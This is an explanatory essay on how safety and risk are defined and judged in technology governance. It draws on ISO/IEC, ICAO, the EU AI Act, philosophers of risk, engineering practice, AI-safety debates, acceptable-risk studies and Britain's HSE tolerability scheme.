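# Safety and Risk in Technology Governance

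## What do "safety" and "risk" mean?

Technology governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions through which societies decide which technologies people may build and use, and on what terms. Safety and risk are central to its disputes over technologies such as aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and artificial intelligence. Safety roughly means freedom from danger. Risk means possible harm or, in technical work, a measure of how likely and how bad that harm is. People ordinarily treat the two as opposites, but engineers and regulators use both words in narrower senses, which do not always match each other or everyday usage.

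The word "safe" entered English around 1280, from the Latin *salvus*, "uninjured, healthy", and at first described the state of a person's body. Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025), in *What is safety?*, date the sense "without risk", which describes a person's surroundings, to the 1580s. They also asked 518 people, most of them in North America and about half of them safety professionals, "what is safety?" The respondents shared a vocabulary, using "risk" and "hazard" most often, but not a definition. They were volunteers and do not represent the whole profession, but if people interested enough to answer a survey on safety cannot agree on its meaning, a wider group probably would not either.

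### Hazard, harm, probability and risk

A steep staircase in a family house is a hazard, which means a source of possible harm, however likely that harm is. A broken hip is a harm. The probability is the chance that someone in the house will fall and break a hip in a given year, and the risk combines that chance with how bad a broken hip is. If the house were locked and empty, the staircase would be just as much a hazard, but the risk would be close to zero because nobody would be there to fall.

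ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) divides the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. On the stairs, these are how often people climb them, how often someone misses a step, and whether there is a handrail to grab. The document, which specialists cite as Guide 51, is a handbook for people who write technical standards. (ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national standards bodies, and IEC covers electrical technology.) It also puts remedies in a fixed order, with designing out the hazard first, then adding guards, then warning users. For stairs, that means choosing a bungalow over a stair gate, and a stair gate over a notice on the wall. ISO/IEC chose this order because even good guards fail and people ignore instructions.

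Expected harm combines all this into one figure by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. In an invented example, the household has a 1 in 5 chance each year of a bruising fall that disrupts two days of somebody's normal life, and a 1 in 100 chance of a fracture that disrupts sixty. The expected harm is 0.2 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or one day a year. This is a long-run average, so nobody may ever lose exactly one day. Adding harms together also requires a common unit. Days work for bruises and fractures, but less obviously for a death, and analysts who compare dangerous technologies often avoid the problem by counting only deaths.

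### The official definitions

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm, where harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. The wording has changed little in decades. The first edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which its drafters took from a 1986 guide, and the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

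The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets common rules for air travel. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines safety as the state in which aviation risks "are reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", and a safety risk as the "predicted probability and severity" of a hazard's possible consequences. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the revised international standard that applies from 26 November 2026, has the same definition of safety. A glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC's *safety*, gives the current definition beside ICAO's 2011 wording, which referred to "the possibility of harm to persons or property damage" instead of "risks".

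Both organisations define safety in terms of risk. Applying either definition takes two steps: estimating a risk, and deciding whether that much of it is acceptable. The first step relies on evidence, but the second also involves values. According to ISO/IEC, the factors that can determine what is tolerable include the current values of society, cost effectiveness, and a balance between "the ideal of absolute safety" and what designers can achieve. ICAO likewise acknowledge that domestic and international norms and culture influence what counts as acceptable performance. How low a risk must be, in numbers, is a separate dispute. By the time an engineer calls a product safe in the official sense, some weighing of danger against cost has already happened, even if people hear "safety comes first" as a promise that nobody will do this.

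The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk but not safety. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, describes risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and "the severity of that harm", which follows Guide 51 almost word for word. Its 68 definitions include "safety component", a part that fulfils "a safety function" or whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property", but this definition is useful only to a reader who already knows what safety means. The Act does not define harm either. It does list the outcomes that make an incident "serious", which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and damage to property, so the Act's concept of harm is broader than the injuries and damage in Guide 51.

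The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU AI Act as essentially product safety legislation with a risk-based approach, in which requirements become stricter as a system's risk increases, up to a ban on practices whose risk is unacceptable. The Act leaves "safety", its aim, undefined and classifies systems by "risk", which it does define.

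Not everyone accepts that safety is simply the inverse of risk. Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, call that view only partially true, and philosophers also dispute it. Blokland and Reniers start from another ISO definition, in which risk is "the effect of uncertainty on objectives" and so includes gains as well as losses. They propose that safety is the condition in which "the likelihood of negative effects on objectives" is low. This definition covers likelihood but not severity, an omission that matters a good deal for the two technologies compared below.

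### Absolute and relative safety

Absolute safety means that the harm cannot happen, while relative safety means that the remaining risk is low enough for people to accept. Someone who lives in a bungalow is absolutely safe from falling down the stairs at home, and someone whose stairs have a handrail and a good carpet is relatively safe from it.

The ISO/IEC and ICAO definitions are both relative. ISO/IEC hold that all products and systems include hazards, so some risk always remains, and that the public misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. They advise drafters to avoid the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", in case buyers take it for a guarantee.

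"Misunderstanding" seems too strong, because the person in the bungalow is right to use "safe" in the absolute sense about that one harm. ISO/IEC have good grounds to deny that a whole product can be absolutely safe, since the bungalow still has a bath to slip in. The relative sense suits people who write rules for products that will carry some danger whatever the rules. The absolute sense is more useful for deciding whether to have the product at all. A society that never builds a machine is absolutely safe from accidents with that machine, but it also goes without whatever the machine would have done, including removing other dangers.

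A product can also stop being safe in this relative sense without changing. ICAO calls aviation safety dynamic because new hazards keep appearing, and airlines and states must keep them under control. The tolerable level of risk can change too. ISO/IEC call for regular reviews of that level, particularly when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction in risk affordable. A car that was safe by the standards of its year may not be safe now, even if nothing on it has worn out.

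### Measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty

*Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), by the American economist Frank Knight, uses "risk" for cases where the probability can be measured and "uncertainty" for cases where it cannot. Knight's example of risk was the champagne trade, in which a steady proportion of bottles burst, so a producer can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A businessman judging whether a new venture will succeed has no such run of similar cases to count. He may put a number on his opinion, but that number is not based on observed frequencies. Knight wanted to explain profit, which he saw as the reward for bearing uncertainty that no insurer could price.

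Safety specialists now speak more often of epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the probabilities or the possible harms due to lack of knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty can shrink as evidence comes in, whereas a fair die stays unpredictable however long one studies it. Unlike Knight's distinction, it also comes in degrees. For example, an engineer may know that a failure rate lies between one in a thousand and one in a million without knowing where.

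The official definitions are of little help with a new technology. Each defines risk in terms of probability, which may be unknown. ISO/IEC's explanation of "safe" covers only protection from "recognized hazards", so a product can fully meet it and still kill someone in a way no one had foreseen.

### Two technologies with the same expected harm

Suppose technology A kills exactly one person every year. Technology B usually kills nobody, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. Both have an expected harm of one death a year, since 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. Expected harm therefore doesn't distinguish a steady yearly death from a small chance of a disaster.

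| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths per century | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of any deaths in a given year | certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a century without deaths | none | about 99% |
| Deaths in the worst year | 1 | 10,000 |

If risk means expected harm, A and B are equally risky. But the official definitions do not require multiplying probability by severity. They use the word "combination" or just name the two together, and A and B are very different combinations. An investor would call B riskier, because its outcomes spread much further from the average.

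Many safety offices do roughly multiply probability by severity. Slides from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, describe grading each from 1 to 3 and multiplying the grades, so a frequent minor harm and a rare severe one both score 3. A and B would probably tie on such a grid, but the tie means little because the grades are ranks, not counts of deaths. If the top severity grade has no upper limit, an accident that killed ten million people would score no higher for severity than one that killed 10,000.

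Whether they are equally safe depends even more on the definition. In the absolute sense, neither is safe. Taken literally, Blokland and Reniers's wording makes A unsafe, because a death is certain, and B safe, because a death is very unlikely. ISO/IEC's explanation of "safe" as protected from recognized hazards that are "likely to cause harm" suggests the same. Under ISO/IEC's formal definition, however, each technology is safe if society tolerates its risk, and a society may well tolerate one and refuse the other. The formal definition is the better guide, because a test based on likelihood alone would count B as safe even if the accident killed everyone on Earth.

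A and B also differ in how well anyone could know the figures. A few years of records would confirm the death rate of A. For B, the 1 in 10,000 can only be an estimate, and correcting it from experience would take a long time. If the estimate is right, the chance of no accident in the first century is 99%. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the chance is still about 90%. A century without an accident would therefore barely help to distinguish the two, though in the second case the expected harm is ten deaths a year.

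Now suppose that the 10,000 people are the whole population of one town. With A, the town loses one resident a year and carries on. With B, the town has a small chance each year of being wiped out. For the town, that would be ruin, a loss that allows no recovery or further choice. The expected harm is the same as before, and people disagree about whether anything important has changed.

On the trade-off framing, people should weigh a technology's dangers against its benefits according to their preferences. A resident who thinks this way may dread B far more than A and demand much more in return for accepting it, but some benefit, perhaps very cheap power, would be enough to persuade her.

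Under the survival framing, a technology must avoid unrecoverable loss before anyone weighs its benefits. A resident who thinks this way first asks whether B could destroy the town, and does not treat cheap power as making up for that risk. She may still have to decide how small a chance of destruction she would accept.

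## Is a safe technology simply a low-risk one?

ISO/IEC and ICAO treat a product as safe once its risk is low enough. Many risk analysts go further and measure risk by expected harm, a practice that spread after the Rasmussen Report, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor accidents. For them, "safer" means only "less expected harm". The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson rejected this view in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006).

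### What expected harm leaves out

Möller, Hansson and Peterson hold that safety depends on the severity of the possible harm, its probability, and the epistemic uncertainty of the people judging it. Expected harm leaves out this uncertainty. Two systems can therefore have the same estimated risk but differ in safety if one estimate rests on long experience and the other is close to a guess. Möller's first thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), concludes that making something safer means reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

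Möller gives the example of a walker in the jungle who comes to an old wooden bridge. In one version, local villagers tell her that bridges of this type break less than once in 10,000 crossings. In the other, a team of scientists examines the bridge and puts the chance of it breaking at 1 in 5,000. Möller thinks the walker could reasonably regard the bridge as safer in the second version, although the stated probability of it breaking is higher.

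The three philosophers also considered adding control to the list, since a passenger may feel safer if the pilot can switch off the autopilot, but they decided against it. A nuclear plant that depends on frequent decisions by badly trained staff is less safe than one that runs almost automatically, and even excellent staff cannot adjust a reactor as fast as a machine can. Control affects safety by making an accident more or less likely, so probability already accounts for it.

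Technologies A and B from the previous section show how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose that A's one death a year comes from fifty years of records, while B's 1 in 10,000 is an estimate by engineers who would not be very surprised if the true figure were a hundred times higher or lower. The table gives the consequences of each possibility for one town and for a thousand towns that each install B.

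| True yearly chance of B's accident | Expected deaths a year in one town | Accidents across 1,000 towns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | one in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | one in 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | one in 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | one a year |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | ten a year |

The engineers' best guess for B, in the middle row, is still one death a year, the same as for A. According to Möller and his colleagues' argument, B is nevertheless less safe than A.

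Part of that judgement can be explained without a new concept of safety. Someone who thinks the five rows equally likely should average them, which gives about 22 deaths a year because the figure in the bottom row is far larger than the others. B then has the greater expected harm, and the engineers' mistake was to report their middle guess as if it were the average. This objection draws on Bayesian decision theory. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004), the theory holds that an ideally rational person gives every statement about the world a definite probability, so epistemic uncertainty always turns into probability. A Bayesian would say that the walker in the jungle doesn't believe the villagers.

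But A and B can also have the same average. An engineer who is 99% sure of the top row and gives the remaining 1% to the bottom row would expect about one death a year from B, the same as from A. No town will experience that average from B, though, because B is either a hundred times safer than A or a hundred times more dangerous.

Good luck with B in one town can offset bad luck in another, but an error in the estimate of its risk would be the same in every town, and building more plants would multiply the effect. This weakens the usual defence of expected harm, which is that choosing the lowest figure minimises deaths in the long run because luck averages out over many independent cases. A year of tests might also show which row is true, so the town gains something by waiting before it builds B, whereas there is nothing left to find out about A. A Bayesian can accept both points, since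 the value of further tests is a standard part of Bayesian theory, but a report that gives only the expected harm leaves them out.

### The reply that risk was badly defined

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, agreed that uncertainty matters, but argued in *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk* (2009) that safety and risk are opposites when risk is not defined as expected harm. He defines risk as the uncertainty about and severity of an activity's consequences for something people value. Under this definition, B is riskier than A for the same reason that Möller and his colleagues call it less safe.

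Aven treats probability as a tool for expressing uncertainty, but one that can mislead. He imagines a 1970s analyst who estimates a 1% chance that a diver on offshore oil projects will develop health problems over the next thirty years. Little evidence at the time supported a higher figure, yet many divers later became seriously ill. The estimate hid how poorly anyone understood the effects of the work.

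Aven includes severity in his definition of risk because uncertainty alone gives absurd results. A country can predict next year's road deaths fairly closely, so a definition based only on uncertainty would rate road travel as low-risk even though thousands of people will die. Technology A is a smaller example of the same problem. It is slightly awkward even for Aven's full definition, because the town knows exactly how many people A will kill and is uncertain only about who they will be.

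Much of this dispute is about terminology. Either vocabulary works if people use it consistently throughout an argument, but it is easy to switch between them. An engineer can correctly report a "low risk" in ISO/IEC's sense for a product that is high-risk in Aven's sense.

Aven's definition of risk leaves some of the disagreement unresolved, because there is no agreed measure of epistemic uncertainty. Some theorists express it as an interval, such as a 5% to 20% chance of an epidemic within ten years, and others assign a degree of reliability to each possible probability. If one technology has a higher probability of harm and another is less well understood, it is often unclear which is riskier under Aven's definition. Comparing expected harm always gives an answer, which probably explains its popularity better than any philosophical argument does.

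Aven and Möller also disagree about whether values belong in the concept of risk. Aven wants to keep the decision-maker's preferences out of it, so that experts can describe a risk and politicians can then decide what to do about it. Möller's second thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), argues that a natural measure, one built only from things like probability and harm, cannot capture risk. One of its reasons concerns how danger is distributed. Cable barriers along a road stop many cars from leaving it and reduce total deaths, but they are very dangerous to motorcyclists. Whether the road has become safer depends partly on whether it matters who bears the danger. Aven's definition lets an analyst list who might be hurt, but the list doesn't determine whether a gain for drivers makes up for a loss to motorcyclists.

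Even if "safer" always meant "less risky", that would not define "safe", which needs a cut-off. ISO/IEC sets the cut-off at whatever risk society tolerates. But in ordinary speech, an activity can be unsafe even when its risk is acceptable. For example, someone may have good reason to go into a burning house to rescue a child, while still saying that it is not safe.

### Does the word have one consistent meaning?

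Hansson later took a more radical position. In *Safety Is an Inherently Inconsistent Concept* (2012), he argued that the concept itself is inconsistent, so better definitions will not solve the problem. Suppose a regulator calls a machine safe if it has no more than a 1 in a million chance of killing someone in a year. A factory with 10,000 of these machines could have about a 1 in 100 chance of a death each year, which most people would call unsafe. Yet each machine is safe, and it seems obvious that adding one safe machine to a safe factory leaves the factory safe. These claims cannot all be true.

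A regulator can avoid ambiguity about what counts as safe by setting one risk limit for each machine and another for the whole site. This works for a written standard but helps less in public debate, where a minister may call each new plant safe, a protester may call the industry unsafe, and both may be right.

Philosophers' intuitions about words are weak evidence for how other people use them, so Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied recorded usage in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security: Applications in Everyday Language*. They examined the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure" in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts. They coded the vocabulary and grammar surrounding each word, which linguists call its behavioral profile, and compared the profiles.

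They found that the three nouns, and "safe" and "secure", each have several common senses, and concluded that a single definition would be extremely difficult to give. Specialists usually define risk as a quantity, but numerical meanings were rare in everyday language. The results only partly confirmed the distinctions specialists draw between the terms. Boholm's doctoral thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*, reports that "safety" and "security" are partly synonyms and that both are opposed to "risk", so ordinary speech gives some support to the view that safety is the antonym of risk.

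People also often call one thing "safer" than another, and Boholm, Möller and Hansson take this as evidence that safety is a matter of degree. If they are right, ISO/IEC's worry that the public hears "safe" as a guarantee is somewhat exaggerated. But the comparative does not prove that safety comes in degrees. We can call one glass emptier than another even though "empty" means that there is nothing in it, and "safer" may similarly mean "closer to safe".

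### Why engineers keep adding protection

Engineers' habits are better evidence of what safety means than word counts are. They often keep adding protection after the calculated risk is low enough, though they could stop there if safety were only low calculated risk.

Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) describes four common practices. Inherently safe design, which is also ISO/IEC's first choice of remedy, includes using fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool. Negative feedback shuts a system down when something goes wrong, as when a train stops because the driver has let go of a handle. Safety factors provide spare strength, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest expected load. Multiple barriers work in sequence, each independent of the others, so that if one fails the next can hold. In his second thesis, Möller counts 24 such principles in the engineering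 literature and argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty explains important features of them.

Safety factors show why a low calculated risk is not enough to make a technology safe. Engineers use them to guard against heavier loads or weaker materials than expected, mistakes in the theory of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Probabilities can describe variations in load and material reasonably well near the average, but not at the extremes. Test data on a material often fit two statistical distributions equally well, and the two can give very different chances of an exceptionally weak sample. The other items that safety factors cover are errors in the engineers' own understanding, and Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

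Hansson's best-known case starts from the *Titanic*, which had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded. People therefore believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a modern shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, and the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer would include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

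Suppose the analysis puts a ship's chance of sinking at 1 in a billion, but one analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and a ship with a mistaken analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the official figure, and almost all of it comes from mistakes in the analysis. Checking the analysis again or carrying lifeboats therefore does far more good than improving a hull that the analysis already rates as almost unsinkable.

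But this calculation also helps Hansson's opponents, who say the chance of a mistake can always be expressed as a probability. Hansson would presumably answer that nobody knows whether one analysis in a thousand is wrong, or one in ten. His own advice also leaves it unclear why possible error would justify one set of lifeboats regardless of cost, but not a second or a third. Extra protection can even be harmful, as when a heavier car protects its occupants but endangers the people it hits. The doctoral thesis *Is it safe?*, on safety factors in toxicology and civil engineering, discusses these countervailing risks.

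A safety factor of 2 is also a human choice. The German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended it for tension in the 1860s, and engineers have since had a century and a half to see which structures failed. That record is a good reason to trust rules of thumb for bridges. A new technology has no such record to support either a risk calculation or a rule of thumb, which strengthens the case for removing the hazard altogether where possible.

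Sweden's planned store for nuclear waste combines several of these ideas. The waste goes into copper canisters surrounded by clay in deep rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, not all of these barriers are needed, but Hansson defends them as protection against failures missing from the calculations. He admits that they may also be a response to public opposition.

### Reliable machines that hurt people

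Backup parts help when something breaks, but many accidents happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built much of her work on this observation. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), written after forty years in safety engineering, she complains that a well-known critic's account of how engineers prevent accidents bears almost no resemblance to what they do.

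Reliability is the probability that a part or system does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Leveson's 1995 definition of safety, as quoted by Peter Ladkin, is "freedom from accidents or losses", which includes neither specifications nor probability. An accident is an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss, and people decide what counts as a loss.

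A system can therefore be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. A crane that won't start is unreliable, but its load won't kill anyone. A valve that opens whenever the software signals it to is reliable, but it will kill a worker if the software opens it while she is cleaning the tank. A better valve would not save her. The fault is that whoever wrote the software's instructions did not consider that someone might be inside.

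The gap between safety and low risk is wider for software. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that hardware parts fail randomly, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, because of its design. Failure rates, which many safety calculations rely on, are therefore a poor guide to software. Simple redundancy doesn't help much either, since a backup computer running the same program will fail in the same way.

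### What "safety" means for AI

Khlaaf mainly objects that AI developers confuse safety with value alignment, the aim of designing AI systems whose goals and behaviour match human values. She argues that to an engineer, value alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what the people behind a system want it to do. Safety concerns the harm that a system may cause even when it meets its requirements. In her view, confusing the two has allowed developers to neglect safety.

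Her example is a self-driving car. The car should get into the correct lane before a turn, a requirement that serves the passenger. A safety requirement protects everyone else on the road by forbidding the car to cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit.

An alignment researcher could answer that human values include not running other people off the road, so a properly aligned car would satisfy both requirements. Khlaaf responds that well-intentioned specifications will still lead to harm, because AI systems are complex and people know little about how they fail, so separate risk assessments remain necessary. Like the argument for lifeboats, this one is good because it does not depend on the specification being right. It gives weaker support to her further claim that alignment isn't part of safety at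 all. If an AI system's own goals are the hazard, changing those goals is a way of designing the hazard out, which engineers have long counted as safety work.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, would prefer to drop the term "AI safety". In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), a letter written during the week of the Paris AI Action Summit, he compares the term to "laptop safety". People can use a laptop well or badly, but the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and he thinks the same is true of AI as a general-purpose technology. He therefore wants people to talk about "responsible AI" and to act against harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes. He also claims that the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, but he gives no evidence for this in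 the letter.

Laptops are a poor example, since their batteries can catch fire. More importantly, Ng concedes that some products are unsafe because of how people build them. He describes an unsafe aeroplane as one with a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot. By that test, whether an AI model is more like a laptop or an aeroplane is a factual question, and Ng's own list of harmful applications includes potentially unsafe medical diagnoses. A careful doctor who relies on a wrong diagnosis from an AI system is in much the same position as the skilled pilot. Researchers also study models that learn the wrong goal in training, a defect that exists before anyone uses the model.

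Designers also bear some responsibility for misuse. Hansson asks how far a bridge designer is responsible for people who climb the arches, drop things on passing boats, or jump. He notes that designers cannot foresee everything but can often solve problems that later users have almost no chance of solving. Similarly, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe, while a member of the public can do little about a stranger's use of the same model.

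Ng is right that safety depends on use, and Khlaaf would agree with him up to a point. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Without such a description, nobody can work out what the hazards are. General-purpose models have no defined domain, and they have so many possible applications that she calls evaluating their safety intractable. Ng concludes from the same range of uses that a model is neither safe nor unsafe, whereas Khlaaf's position implies that nobody can yet say it is safe. She wants developers to state domains so that someone can check.

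A related dispute concerns which research counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, as well as on AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape human control. It leaves out research with other aims, such as determining whether the power of those who run AI systems is legitimate.

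Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini find that many people in the field accept this definition but talk as if only catastrophes mattered. Their evidence is mostly quotations from papers, websites and mission statements. The quotations clearly emphasize catastrophe, but several include the words "particularly" or "with emphasis on", which do not exclude other harms. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on AI goals.

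They judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common, and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm. The second test matters because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. They prefer the broad definition on both tests, and they want efforts against every kind of harm to compete on their merits, without what they call arbitrary distinctions. People who hold the survival framing are unlikely to agree that separating catastrophe from other harms is arbitrary. They could accept that bias and extinction both belong to AI safety and still object to ranking them on one list, because extinction, unlike a biased system, cannot be corrected later.

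## How much risk counts as safe, and who decides?

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the American scientist William Lowrance wrote that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. He treated measuring risk and judging safety as different jobs. Scientists can measure the risk of a food colouring by feeding it to rats and estimating how many cancers it would cause in people. Whether that number is acceptable is a value judgment on which toxicologists have no special authority. Lowrance thought the public or its representatives should make that judgment.

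The definition doesn't fit every case, as the rescue from the burning house showed. It also makes the two jobs look more separate than they are, because an analyst who counts deaths but not injuries has made a value judgement before the public sees any figures. Still, Lowrance describes fairly well what regulators do. Regulators struggle in practice because they need to know how much risk the public accepts, and the public has rarely told them.

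### What people already put up with

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident statistics to judge what counts as safe. His 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* assumes that society has arrived, by trial and error, at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of its activities. If so, an analyst can infer how much risk people accept from the risks they already live with, without asking them. Economists call this method revealed preference.

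Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit in money. For a voluntary activity such as skiing, he used what the average participant spends on it. For an involuntary one such as living with electric power, he used what it adds to average income. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

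Other writers began to cite these results almost as laws of human behaviour, although Starr had qualified them. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new lines to the same data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit assigned to it. Without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. The two new lines cross, so they are not separated by a constant factor of 1,000.

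Single assumptions also changed the results greatly. Starr estimated that electricity was worth about $1,000 a year to each American, based on how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally simple method, based on the output of the utility industry, gives about $100. Starr had also found a cubic relationship between miners' wages and their accident rates. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the risk, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, the relationship became nearly linear.

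Starr's numbers are therefore weak, although Otway and Cohen agree that people care about whether they control a risk and can avoid it. His larger assumption, that accident records reveal which risks people accept, is harder to fix. The records show what happened to people, who may have known little about the danger or had no alternative. Car travel became far more common in the twentieth century as it became safer, but incomes also rose, and people may have driven more because they could afford cars.

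### What people say they would accept

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption with a questionnaire in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power. Participants judged how risky each one was, how much it benefited society, and how much risk would be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine qualities, such as whether people took them voluntarily and whether the danger was new.

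The participants thought most current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's existing risk and its benefits. If society had already found the right balance, they should have called most existing risks acceptable and seen the more dangerous activities as more beneficial. They did judge higher risks acceptable for more beneficial activities, so they were willing to trade safety for benefits but did not think existing risks reflected good trade-offs.

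The seventy-six people surveyed were politically active and were not a national sample, and they could call a risk too high without giving anything up. Later surveys, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein review in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, still gave broadly similar results. They also showed that people's acceptance of a risk depends on whether it is voluntary, how familiar it is, whether they can control it, who bears it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Dread mattered most. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

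Experts, by contrast, judged riskiness mainly by expected deaths per year. Laypeople could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but they meant more than that by "risk". These experts would rate technologies A and B from the first section as equally risky, while many laypeople would rate B higher because it could kill 10,000 people in a day.

Some of these differences make sense and can't be put down to emotion alone. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, yet it changed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that an accident matters partly because it gives information about future trouble. If nobody knows whether B's chance of disaster is 1 in a million or 1 in 100, a near miss is a good reason to suspect the worse figure, even if nobody is hurt.

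Survey averages can also hide differences in how people relate risks to benefits, which makes it harder to infer a trade-off from them. Slovic and colleagues report a study by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted people by how they thought about risks and benefits. One group associated high benefits with low risks, and low benefits with high risks. People who think this way have little to trade off, because they see each technology as either good or bad on both counts.

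### The price of a small risk

Governments usually express people's preferences about risk in money by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each person in a city of 100,000 would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality, which is a better name because the figure is not the price of a particular person's life.

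Economists estimate the figure from wages in dangerous jobs or by asking people what they would pay for a safer road or product. The wage method is another use of revealed preference and has the problem Otway and Cohen found with the miners, that pay for danger is hard to separate from pay for everything else. The survey method is not obviously more reliable, since Britain's official value rests largely on a 1990s study of 167 people.

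The value governments place on preventing one death differs widely between countries. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, roughly four times the British figure. Americans are richer than the British, but not four times richer, so much of the gap must come from how economists in each country measured the value.

If a life is valued at £2 million, multiplying that value by expected deaths gives technologies A and B the same cost, £2 million a year each. But the method applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who would accept £20 to face an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept £2 million to face certain death, so economic models that put a price on human extinction have to make further assumptions.

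### Britain's tolerability scheme

Britain puts limits on this kind of calculation. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He believed that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people knew too little about how regulators judged nuclear safety to form an opinion.

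HSE responded with a document on nuclear power stations, and in 2001 extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when people are willing to live with it for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and trying to reduce it. ISO/IEC, by contrast, treats "tolerable" as a synonym of "acceptable". HSE's scheme divides risks into three regions.

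| Yearly risk of death to one person | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in rare circumstances | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | between the two limits | between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE's risk limits for workers and the public differ by a factor of 10, which resembles Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks, though his factor was 1,000. HSE set the upper limit for workers partly by looking at the risks in the most dangerous industries, so its scheme is also based partly on the risks people have tolerated in the past.

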